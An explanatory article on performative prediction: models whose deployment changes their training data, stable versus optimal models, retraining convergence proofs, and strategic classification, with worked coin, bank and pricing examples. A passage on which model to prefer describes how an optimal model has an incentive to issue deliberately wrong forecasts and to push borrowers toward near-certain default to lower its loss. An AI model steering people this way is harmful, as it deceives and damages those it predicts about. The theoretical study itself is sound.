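# Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning: learners that change their own training data

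## What does it mean for a model to change the data it learns from?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes what they predict. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The bank charges high-risk applicants a higher interest rate, which makes repayments harder to meet and default more likely than the model had estimated. When the bank later trains a new model on its recent loans, the data include defaults that the old model's scores helped cause. The new model's scores lead to new interest rates, which affect defaults again, and the loop continues for as long as the bank lends this way.

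The bank's data can also change in a second way. Applicants who learn that a model is scoring them may change their payment patterns to get a better score, and the correlations the model found in the old records then stop holding. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, consider this harder to fix, because the bank could perhaps handle the first by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They add that the data can change even when nobody is trying to game the model. For example, a navigation system that sends every driver leaving a concert down the same side road makes its own travel-time estimate wrong.

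### From a fixed distribution to a distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning has no place for such a loop. The learner receives examples z = (x, y), where x is a list of features (income, past payments) and y is the outcome (default or no default). All the examples come from one probability distribution D, which stays the same whatever the learner does. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with those parameters does on the example z. With squared loss, for instance, ℓ is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. The expected risk of the model is its average loss over the distribution:

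Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Training is a search for the θ that makes the risk small. Because the data distribution D does not depend on θ, a low risk on a large enough sample of past data is good evidence of a low risk on future data.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution with a distribution map, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the examples that appear when the model with parameters θ is in use. The map is causal, in that D(θ) describes the data that would follow if someone set the model's parameters to θ, which may differ from the data recorded alongside similar models in the past. The learner generally does not know the map and can only deploy a model and collect a sample of the resulting data.

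The natural measure of a model is now its performative risk, the expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ does two jobs, since it fixes both the predictions and the data on which the predictions count. Pulling the two jobs apart gives the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

which is the loss of a model φ on data that a different model θ produced. Setting φ equal to θ gives back PR(θ). The decoupled risk is the quantity a practitioner can actually estimate. A bank that has been running θ can test any number of candidates φ on its records, but every one of those tests yields a value of DPR(θ, φ). To learn PR(φ) the bank would have to put φ to work, or else know a good deal about how borrowers react.

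A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two can differ. The learner forecasts tosses of a biased coin, and each toss comes with a feature x, either +1 or −1. The model's forecast of heads is ½ + θx, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the model, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. If μ = ε = 0.2 and the learner starts from θ = 0, forecasting even odds on every toss, heads come up 70% of the time when x = +1 and 30% when x = −1. Under squared loss, the best fit to these data is φ = 0.2, with DPR(0, 0.2) = 0.21. When the learner deploys this model, the forecast of 70% raises the actual frequency of heads to 74% when x = +1, and the performative risk is PR(0.2) = 0.194.

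The loss fell even though the forecast was exactly right on the old data and is four points off on the new data. This is because a coin that lands heads 74% of the time is easier to predict than one that lands heads 70% of the time, and the gain outweighs the small error. If ε is −0.2 instead, the chance of heads falls to 66% and the performative risk is 0.226. In both cases, the loss of 0.21 was correct for the old data but wrong for the new data.

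In the coin example, the prediction affects only the outcome y, not the feature x. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies this narrower case, which fits many medical predictions. A forecast of heart disease can change a patient's treatment, and so the chance of disease, but not how much the patient smoked in the past. The general map D(θ) also covers applicants who change their features and changes in who applies.

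### Predictions that come true and predictions that defeat themselves

The sign of ε in the coin example separates self-fulfilling predictions, which make the predicted outcome more likely, from self-defeating (or self-negating) ones, which make it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a clinical example of each. Some hospitals use models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient may die as a result. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care, which may prevent the readmission.

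The usual way to test a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, and both loops make that test unreliable. A death that the mortality model helped to cause would count as a correct prediction, while the readmission model's prediction would count as a false alarm in the case where it had been most useful. Neither hospital can tell from the outcomes alone what would have happened under a different model, and retraining on those outcomes carries the same problem into the next model.

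### Where the idea came from

Economists and sociologists encountered the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast.

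The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Merton thought this pattern was unique to human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. He also argued that a false prediction of this kind is hard to dislodge because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof. He mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents itself from coming true, only in a footnote.

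Grunberg and Modigliani replied formally to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon the same year in his work on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because the forecaster doesn't share them. If R(P) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction P, the prediction comes true when P = R(P). A value that R maps to itself is called a fixed point of R, a term used throughout the theory.

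The 1954 papers showed that a fixed point exists whenever R is continuous and the outcome is bounded. When the prediction and outcome are single numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against prediction starts at or above the diagonal on the left edge and ends at or below it on the right edge. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal. For example, if a candidate loses some votes after a good poll, so that R(P) = 0.7 − 0.2P, then publishing 60% produces 58%, and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 58.3% produces 58.3%. If R has a jump, a fixed point may not exist. If the candidate gets 60% of the vote whenever the published figure is below one half and 40% otherwise, no published figure comes true.

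This only partly answers Morgenstern. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how much the public believes forecasts, so a correct prediction may exist even if no one can make it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found in a model of markets under uncertainty that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster works from a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the prediction, as Perdomo notes.

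Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the question into machine learning in 2020, in the first version of their paper on the bank. They took the word "performative" from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something instead of describing something. In the setting economists studied in 1954, a forecaster issued one figure about an aggregate and could get it right if the figure stayed private. A machine learning model issues a separate prediction for each person, from features that the person may be able to change. It also belongs to a limited family of functions that may contain no perfect predictor even when nobody reacts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute to this last difference the gap between a performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, and a performatively optimal one, which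 has the lowest performative risk.

### What the basic definition assumes

Because θ is the only argument of D(θ), the data depend only on the model now in use and not on anything that came before it. If the bank deploys the same model in January and again in June, with a different one in between, both periods must yield the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. The response is also immediate, so everything the learner collects after deployment comes from D(θ). In this setup, only the model changes the data. An ageing population or a recession would change a hospital's or a bank's records too, but D(θ) does not account for such changes.

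A real bank would violate all of these assumptions. A borrower who defaulted under last year's model carries the default into this year's application, and loans can take years to go bad. Perdomo and colleagues accepted the restriction because researchers on concept drift, the general problem of learning from a distribution that changes over time for any reason, had found the problem too general to agree easily on a common language or even an objective. If the deployed model alone determines the distribution, PR(θ) is a definite number for each θ, so it makes sense to look for the θ that minimizes it. Later work has loosened the assumptions, in some cases by letting the response depend on the past. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) also analyses maps that change from one round of retraining to the next.

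The definition is otherwise very permissive. It doesn't specify how the model changes the data, so the people behind the data may be calculating, careless or unaware that a model exists. It also doesn't limit how large or how smooth the response is, and only particular theorems add such limits as conditions.

### Policies, values and equilibria

Reinforcement learning deals with learners that act again and again. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, the learner picks an action and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A bank that revises a customer's credit limit every month fits the description roughly: the state is the customer's balance and payment history, the action is the new limit, and the reward is the month's profit. A policy, usually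 π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward the learner can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy affects the learner's data by affecting which states the learner visits, but the rewards and transition probabilities stay the same. In performative reinforcement learning, these may also change with the policy, as they would if customers began to spend differently once they understood how the bank sets its limits.

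Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that performative prediction is a special case of a Markov decision process. The action is the choice of a model θ, the distribution map is the transition rule, and low risk corresponds to high reward. Because the basic setup has no memory, it is even closer to a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and no state carries over. However, a bandit learner observes only the payoff of the option it chose, while a learner that deploys θ receives a sample from D(θ) and can use it to estimate DPR(θ, φ) for every other model φ.

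When the environment contains other learners, the vocabulary comes from game theory. A strategy is a player's full plan for a game, possibly a random one, and plays the same role as a policy. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. An equilibrium is again a fixed point, here of the rule that each player switches to a best response to the others. Retraining has much the same form, with the data in the opponent's place, because the bank fits the best model it can to the borrowers that its last model produced.

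## How does the model that survives retraining differ from the best model?

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. In terms of the decoupled risk, θ_S is stable when

DPR(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ DPR(θ_S, φ) for every model φ.

A bank that deploys a stable model and retrains on the resulting loans gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, so θ_O is optimal when

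DPR(θ_O, θ_O) ≤ DPR(φ, φ) for every model φ.

A stable model does at least as well as any rival φ on the data that the stable model produces. An optimal model does at least as well on the data it produces as any rival φ would do on the data that φ would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes an optimum hard to verify. A bank can check for stability with the records from one deployment, but to certify an optimum it would have to know how borrowers would respond to every other model.

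### Two answers for one coin

The biased coin from the previous section, with a forecast of ½ + θx and a true probability of ½ + μx + εθx, has both a stable model and an optimal one, and they are different. When an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even if the forecast equals the true probability, and (p − f)² is the extra cost of forecasting the wrong probability. Putting in the coin's values of p and f gives the formula that Perdomo and colleagues derive:

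PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

A learner who ignores the influence of the forecast fits only the coin's own bias and chooses θ = μ. In a stable model, the forecast matches the coin that it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The lowest point of the quadratic is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), provided that ε is below ½. With μ = ε = 0.2, the models compare as follows:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads at x = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Performative risk |
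|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence ignored | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, and the optimal forecast is almost seven points too high. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the squared error, but it also raises the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 76.7%, which lowers the unavoidable error from 0.1875 to 0.1789. If a higher forecast instead makes heads less likely, with ε = −0.2, the stable model correctly forecasts 66.7%. The optimal model forecasts 64.3%, and the coin lands heads 67.1% of the time. In both cases the optimal forecast errs in the direction that makes the coin more lopsided.

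A problem can also have an optimum but no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 if the forecast θ is ½ or more and 1 if it is less. Retraining on the resulting data always changes the forecast, so no model is stable, yet θ = ½ has the lowest performative risk, ¼. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every model is stable but only θ = 0 is optimal. The average outcome is θx when the learner deploys θ, so every forecast is right on average, but the outcomes scatter more widely around the forecast as θ grows.

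### Fitting the data and steering them

The gradient of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes in each parameter, and training usually works by taking small steps against it. To find the gradient of the performative risk, write the risk as an integral over possible examples, where p_θ(z) is the probability density of the example z under D(θ):

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz.

Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms. Writing ∇p_θ as p_θ ∇log p_θ turns both into averages over the data:

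∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The first term is the ordinary training gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the model changed and the data stayed fixed. The second is the steering term, which measures how the loss would change if the data shifted and the predictions stayed fixed. A step against the steering term makes high-loss examples rarer.

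For the coin, the fitting term is 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ and the steering term is −2εθ. At the stable model, θ = 0.25, the fitting term is zero and the steering term is −0.1, so a larger θ would lower the risk. At the optimum, the fitting term is 0.133 and the steering term is −0.133. Ordinary training on the optimal model's data would therefore move θ back down.

A learner that leaves out the steering term can do much worse than one that includes it. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, consider a seller who sets prices to maximize revenue. Suppose there is one product, and average demand at price θ is 10 − θ. If the seller charges 4 and treats the resulting demand of 6 as fixed, revenue appears to rise with the price. The same is true at every price below 10, so a seller who keeps raising the price in small steps stops only at 10, where average demand and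 revenue are zero. The steering term accounts for the customers lost as the price rises, and including it leads to a price of 5 and a revenue of 25.

### How far apart can the two models be?

Much of optimization theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss, for which going downhill leads to the lowest point. A loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward at least as steeply as the parabola γθ²/2. The performative risk may lack this property even when the loss has it. With the coin held fixed, squared error is bowl-shaped in θ, but the coin's response subtracts 2εθ² from it. Perdomo and colleagues note that the performative risk becomes concave, like an upturned bowl, once ε passes ½. Beyond that point, a more extreme forecast reduces the coin's randomness faster than it adds forecasting error.

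Miller and colleagues use a different example to show how badly retraining can then do. In a one-parameter version, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, every example takes the value z = 0.6θ, and θ can range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is −0.1θ², so the best models are the two extremes. The best fit to the data that θ produces is 0.6θ. A learner who starts at 10 and retrains therefore moves to 6, then 3.6, and approaches 0, while the risk rises from −10 to −3.6, then −1.3, and toward 0. The model at 0 is the only stable one, and it has the highest risk of any model in the range. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in risk between the stable model and the best models arbitrarily large.

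There is a limit on the distance between the two models when the data respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that any stable model and any optimal model are at most

2Lε/γ

apart, under the following conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ.
- The loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, meaning that moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most L.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples in one distribution to obtain the other.

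The proof compares the optimal model's loss on its own data with its loss on the stable model's data. Let r be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss at least γr²/2 higher than the stable model's. When each model is evaluated on its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. The optimal model's loss must therefore differ by at least γr²/2 between the two sets of data. The data move by at most εr, so the loss can change by at most Lεr. Hence γr²/2 ≤ Lεr, and r is at most 2Lε/γ.

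For the coin with θ between 0 and ½, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083. In the example where retraining finds the worst model, L is 10 and γ is 1, so the limit is 12. No model is more than 10 away from the stable one, so this limit rules out no model. A small ε keeps the limit small only if L is not too large and γ is not too small.

### Strategic classification as a Stackelberg game

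The bank's applicants who adjust their finances to get a better score are an example of strategic classification, where a game determines the distribution map. The bank deploys a classifier θ. An applicant with true features x then presents the features x′ that maximize

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

where u is the benefit of having the features x′ under the classifier and c is the cost of changing x into x′. In the simulations by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants can change how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold. Each wants a low predicted risk of default, so u = −θ·x′, and the cost is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). The best response is x′ = x − εθ. The cheaper it is to change the features, the larger ε becomes, and the same ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The changes don't affect whether the applicant repays.

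This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and chooses a best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given how the follower will respond. The bank's loss after committing to θ is PR(θ), so its equilibrium strategy is the performatively optimal classifier.

A stable classifier corresponds to a Nash equilibrium because the bank's model is the best fit to the features that applicants now present, and those features are the applicants' best response to the model. The bank takes the features as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader chooses the classifier partly for its effect on them. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, observe that one can read any distribution map as the best response of a population with unspecified preferences.

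### How can a learner find the optimum when it doesn't know the response?

The learner can estimate the fitting term by averaging the gradient of the loss over its current records. The steering term depends on how the data would change if the model changed slightly, which records from a single deployment don't show. Every method for finding the optimum has to get this information from further deployments, assumptions about how the data respond to the model, or both.

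Izzo and colleagues estimate the steering term directly. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), assumes the learner knows the type of distribution but not how it depends on θ. For example, the features might follow a normal distribution whose mean shifts with the model. The learner deploys several slightly different models, estimates the mean after each one, and divides the changes in the mean by the changes in θ. This requires at least as many recent deployments as the model has parameters, which makes it impractical for large models. If the deployed models are too similar, sampling noise hides the change in the mean, and if they are too different, the estimated slope is inaccurate.

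On synthetic data in which spammers adapt to a spam filter, PerfGD had a performative loss about 9% lower than ordinary gradient steps. In a regression problem with a large gap between the stable and optimal models, it reduced the loss more than tenfold. The main convergence proof covers only one-parameter models with normally distributed data and assumes the performative risk is convex. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the method to populations that take time to adapt.

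If the performative risk isn't convex, a learner that follows its gradient downhill may stop at a poor model. Miller and colleagues give conditions that guarantee convexity. Besides strong convexity of the loss and ε-sensitivity, they require that the gradient of the loss change by at most β when an example moves by one unit. They also require mixture dominance, which means that any fixed model's loss on the data produced by the average of two other models is no higher than the average of its losses on the data that the two models produce separately. Under these conditions the performative risk is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), and no higher threshold works in general.

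Retraining converges for any ε below γ/β, which is twice the threshold that guarantees a convex performative risk. Between the two thresholds, a learner can retrain to a stable model even though the performative risk may not be convex. In the example where retraining finds the worst model, β = γ = 1, so ε = 0.6 lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.

Some responses keep the performative risk convex no matter how strong they are. For example, Miller and colleagues describe an election forecast, scored by squared error, that shifts the expected margin by an amount linear in θ. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) shows that the performative risk still has useful properties near a given model when the decoupled risk satisfies conditions weaker than convexity.

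If the risk is convex, the learner can also search by trial and error, deploying small random variations of its model and moving towards those with a lower loss. This requires no description of how the model changes the data, but it is slow. A model with d parameters needs on the order of d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' bandit algorithm does not require convexity. It uses the sample from each deployed model θ to estimate DPR(θ, φ) for untried models φ. The data that φ would produce differ from the current data by at most ε times the distance between the models, so PR(φ) must lie within Lε‖θ − φ‖ of the estimate. In the coin example, deploying θ = 0 once bounds the risk of the untried model θ = ⅓ between 0.161 and 0.294, and the true value is 0.183. The learner can discard a model without deploying it if its range lies entirely above another model's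 range.

They measure the cost of the search by its regret, the total amount by which the risks of the deployed models exceed the lowest possible risk. After T deployments it is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

The dimension d is at most roughly the number of parameters, and it is smaller when few models come close to the optimum. If the data don't respond to the model, only the √T term remains. If they do respond and d is 10, the second term, averaged over deployments, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/12). Halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments, so the guarantee is of little use to a bank that updates its model once a month.

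A learner that can guess the form of the response needs far fewer deployments. In Lin and Zrnic's *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023), the learner starts with a "distribution atlas", a family of possible distribution maps. It deploys a varied set of random models, chooses the map that best fits the results, and minimizes the performative risk calculated from that map. An atlas of linear responses is enough for the coin. If θ = 0 yields 70% heads at x = +1 and θ = 0.5 yields 80%, then μ and ε are both 0.2 and the optimum is ⅓.

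Miller and colleagues had already used this approach for data that shift linearly with θ, and showed that it needs on the order of d/Δ samples when the data have about as many dimensions as the model. In their simulation of credit scoring with a very weak response, a few thousand samples were enough, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Both methods produced more accurate models than algorithms that search for stable models. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence against stable models, but because the response was so weak, some of the difference may come from how well each algorithm converged.

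The atlas may not contain the true response. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) considers, for example, a response with a quadratic term and an atlas that allows only straight lines. If at least one of the two risk functions is strongly convex, the paper gives a limit on the distance between the calculated optimum and the true one, based on how badly the atlas fits. The distance is zero if the atlas contains the true response, but even then the bank has to gather its data by scoring real applicants with models it chose at random.

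### Which model should the learner want?

Perdomo and colleagues present stability as desirable because a stable model fits the outcomes that follow from its use and doesn't need retraining. Izzo and colleagues object that training should aim for low loss after deployment, and that a stable model may fall far short of that or may not exist. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem sound only because everyone nearby repeats them.

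The coin shows what is attractive about stability. A forecaster who uses the optimal model announces an 83% chance of heads, knowing that the announcement will produce 77%. The forecaster publishes a wrong figure because it makes the coin easier to predict. A lender scored on squared error has a similar incentive with borrowers. Correct forecasts have an expected error of 0.0475 for borrowers who default 95% of the time and 0.21 for borrowers who default 30% of the time. If the lender could drive the second group into near-certain default, its score would improve. The steering term is what brings this incentive into training, and retraining leaves it out. (Whether trained systems actually change people in this way is a separate, empirical question.)

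Influencing people may also make it harder to learn about them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample will do on the whole population when the sample or the population may react to the model. It illustrates the results with German employment records, in a setting where job centres offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centres send to training, the weaker the worst-case guarantee on the model's error, though the actual error need not grow.

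A stable model can still influence people harmfully, however. Miller and colleagues give the example of a student who stops studying after a model predicts a poor exam result. The prediction comes true, so retraining on the result gives no reason to change it. Retraining alone neither rewards the model for discouraging the student nor penalizes it for doing so.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the loss measures. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for undesirable data, such as a high default rate. For a fixed set of records, this penalty is the same for every candidate model, so a bank that only retrains will arrive at the same stable models with or without it. The penalty does affect which model is optimal, because finding the optimum involves comparing the default rates that different models would cause. The steering term, which favours near-certain default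 under squared error alone, can then favour fewer defaults if the bank gives the penalty enough weight relative to accuracy.

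## When does repeated retraining settle on one model?

In the biased coin example, retraining can settle quickly. With μ = ε = 0.2, the best fit to the data that θ produces is 0.2 + 0.2θ. A learner who starts at 0 deploys 0.2, then 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and the distance to the stable model at 0.25 shrinks by a factor of five in every round. If the coin moves against the forecast, with ε = −0.2, the learner deploys 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664. These models alternate above and below the stable model at 0.1667 but approach it just as fast.

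Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining behaves this way whenever the loss and the distribution map meet three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, so with one parameter its slope rises by at least γ per unit.
- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β when either the parameters or the example moves by one unit.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive.

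If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θ_S. A learner who starts from any model θ₀ and retrains t times ends up with a model θ_t that satisfies

‖θ_t − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2, which matches the factor of five. With a ratio of 0.2, the distance falls to a thousandth of its initial value within five rounds, while it may take 66 rounds with a ratio of 0.9.

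Measuring θ in different units doesn't help the learner meet the condition. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε, but it also halves the gradient's response to the data and divides γ by four, so the ratio in the condition stays the same.

### Why the models get closer together

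The proof compares the results of retraining after two different deployments. Suppose one bank deploys θ and an identical bank deploys θ′, and each retrains on its own data. Let a be the best fit to D(θ) and b the best fit to D(θ′). With a single parameter, the argument goes as follows.

1. Since a minimizes the expected loss on D(θ), the slope of that loss is zero at a. Strong convexity makes the slope change by at least γ per unit, so on D(θ) the slope at b has a size of at least γ|a − b|.
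2. Since b minimizes the expected loss on D(θ′), the slope at b is zero on D(θ′). At the same point b, then, the slopes on the two sets of data differ by at least γ|a − b|.
3. The two sets of data are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart, and moving an example by one unit changes the slope by at most β. The slopes at b can therefore differ by at most βε|θ − θ′|.

Together these give γ|a − b| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|, or

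|a − b| ≤ (εβ/γ) · |θ − θ′|.

The curvature γ keeps the two new models close together, and the difference in the data, which is at most proportional to ε, pushes them apart. When the ratio is below 1, the effect of the curvature is stronger, so the banks' models are closer after retraining than before. With many parameters, the same argument applies to the slope along the line between a and b. It also holds when a best fit lies at the edge of the allowed range, where the slope need not be zero.

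The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. It applies to every rule that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. There must be at least one because the learner's successive moves shrink geometrically. If the first round moves the model by 1 and the ratio is ½, later rounds move it by at most ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These moves have a finite total, so the model converges to a limit, which retraining leaves unchanged.

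### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. The one for curvature uses the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive too, and the best fit is the lowest θ available, −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the best fit is then 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The model at 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. The performative risk is εβθ², so 0 is also the optimal model, and −1 and 1 are the two worst.

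The loss in this example is convex but not strongly convex, which prevents convergence here but usually only slows training on a fixed distribution. Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 to the loss can make retraining converge, because the best fit becomes −(εβ/γ)θ as long as that lies within the range. If εβ/γ is ½, a learner that starts at 1 moves to −½, ¼ and −⅛, and so approaches 0. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty whenever a loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex.

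The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink,

C·max(−1, yθ) + γ(θ − 1)²/2,

again with y = εθ. At the kink, a tiny change in the data can change the slope by a large amount. If C is large, the learner first makes yθ as low as −1 and only then tries to stay near 1. With ε = 0.1, deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.2, and the best fit is −5. Deploying −5 gives y = −0.5, and the best fit is 2 again.

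If the loss has both properties but the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can diverge. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)², for which β = γ and the ratio is therefore ε, and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Retraining on the data that θ produces then gives 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. With ε = 1, each round adds 1 and no stable model exists. With ε = 1.1, there is a stable model at −10, but retraining from 0 moves away from it, giving 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on.

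The sensitivity condition fails in the earlier example with no stable model, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Forecasts just above and just below ½ are almost identical, but their outcomes differ by 1, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. Retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, each with a performative risk of 1, the highest possible.

A stable model can exist under much weaker conditions than these. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists whenever the distribution map has finite sensitivity, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameter set is closed and bounded. These conditions do not ensure that retraining finds the stable model, because the example with the loss βyθ meets all of them and retraining still fails to find it.

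The counterexamples show that no higher threshold on εβ/γ would work for every problem, though retraining may still converge on some problems above the threshold. Convergence can also be proved for more problems under other assumptions or with other methods. For instance, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* obtains convergence on a broader class of problems by also fitting data from earlier rounds. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel link the need for strong convexity to measuring sensitivity in the model's parameters.

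### Small steps instead of full retraining

Finding the exact best fit in every round can be expensive. In repeated gradient descent, the learner takes one step on the current data and redeploys:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η·E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t),

where η is the step size. This follows only the fitting term of the gradient, so the method looks for a stable model and not an optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues could prove that gradient descent converges only for a smaller range of sensitivities than full retraining. Even with very small steps, their proof needed ε to be below γ/(β + γ), and they left open whether this stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that, with a suitable step size, gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β, provided that the stable model isn't at the edge of the allowed range. At or above γ/β, it fails on some problems for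 every choice of step sizes.

In one example, the loss is −βzθ + γθ²/2 and the data are at z = 1 + εθ. The expected gradient is (γ − εβ)θ − β, so the data's response to the model reduces the curvature from γ to γ − εβ. Small gradient steps lead to the stable model if γ − εβ is positive, but every step leads away from it if γ − εβ is negative.

Full retraining and gradient descent can still behave differently on the same problem. If the loss is βyθ and the outcome is y = εθ, the gradient is εβθ. Small gradient descent steps therefore move θ steadily to 0, while full retraining makes it jump between 1 and −1.

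### The cost of working from samples

So far, the learner has seen the whole distribution D(θ) in each round. A real bank sees a finite number of loans. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on samples brings the model within a distance δ of the stable one, with high probability, if ε is below γ/(2β) and the number of samples per round is on the order of

(1/(εδ))^m,

up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. The distributions must also have thin tails. The threshold is half the earlier one because sampling error adds to the shift in the data. As long as the model is more than δ away from the stable one, the error is no larger than the greatest shift that ε allows, so together they act like a shift of twice that size. Once the model is within δ, the noise can move it about but is unlikely to push it out.

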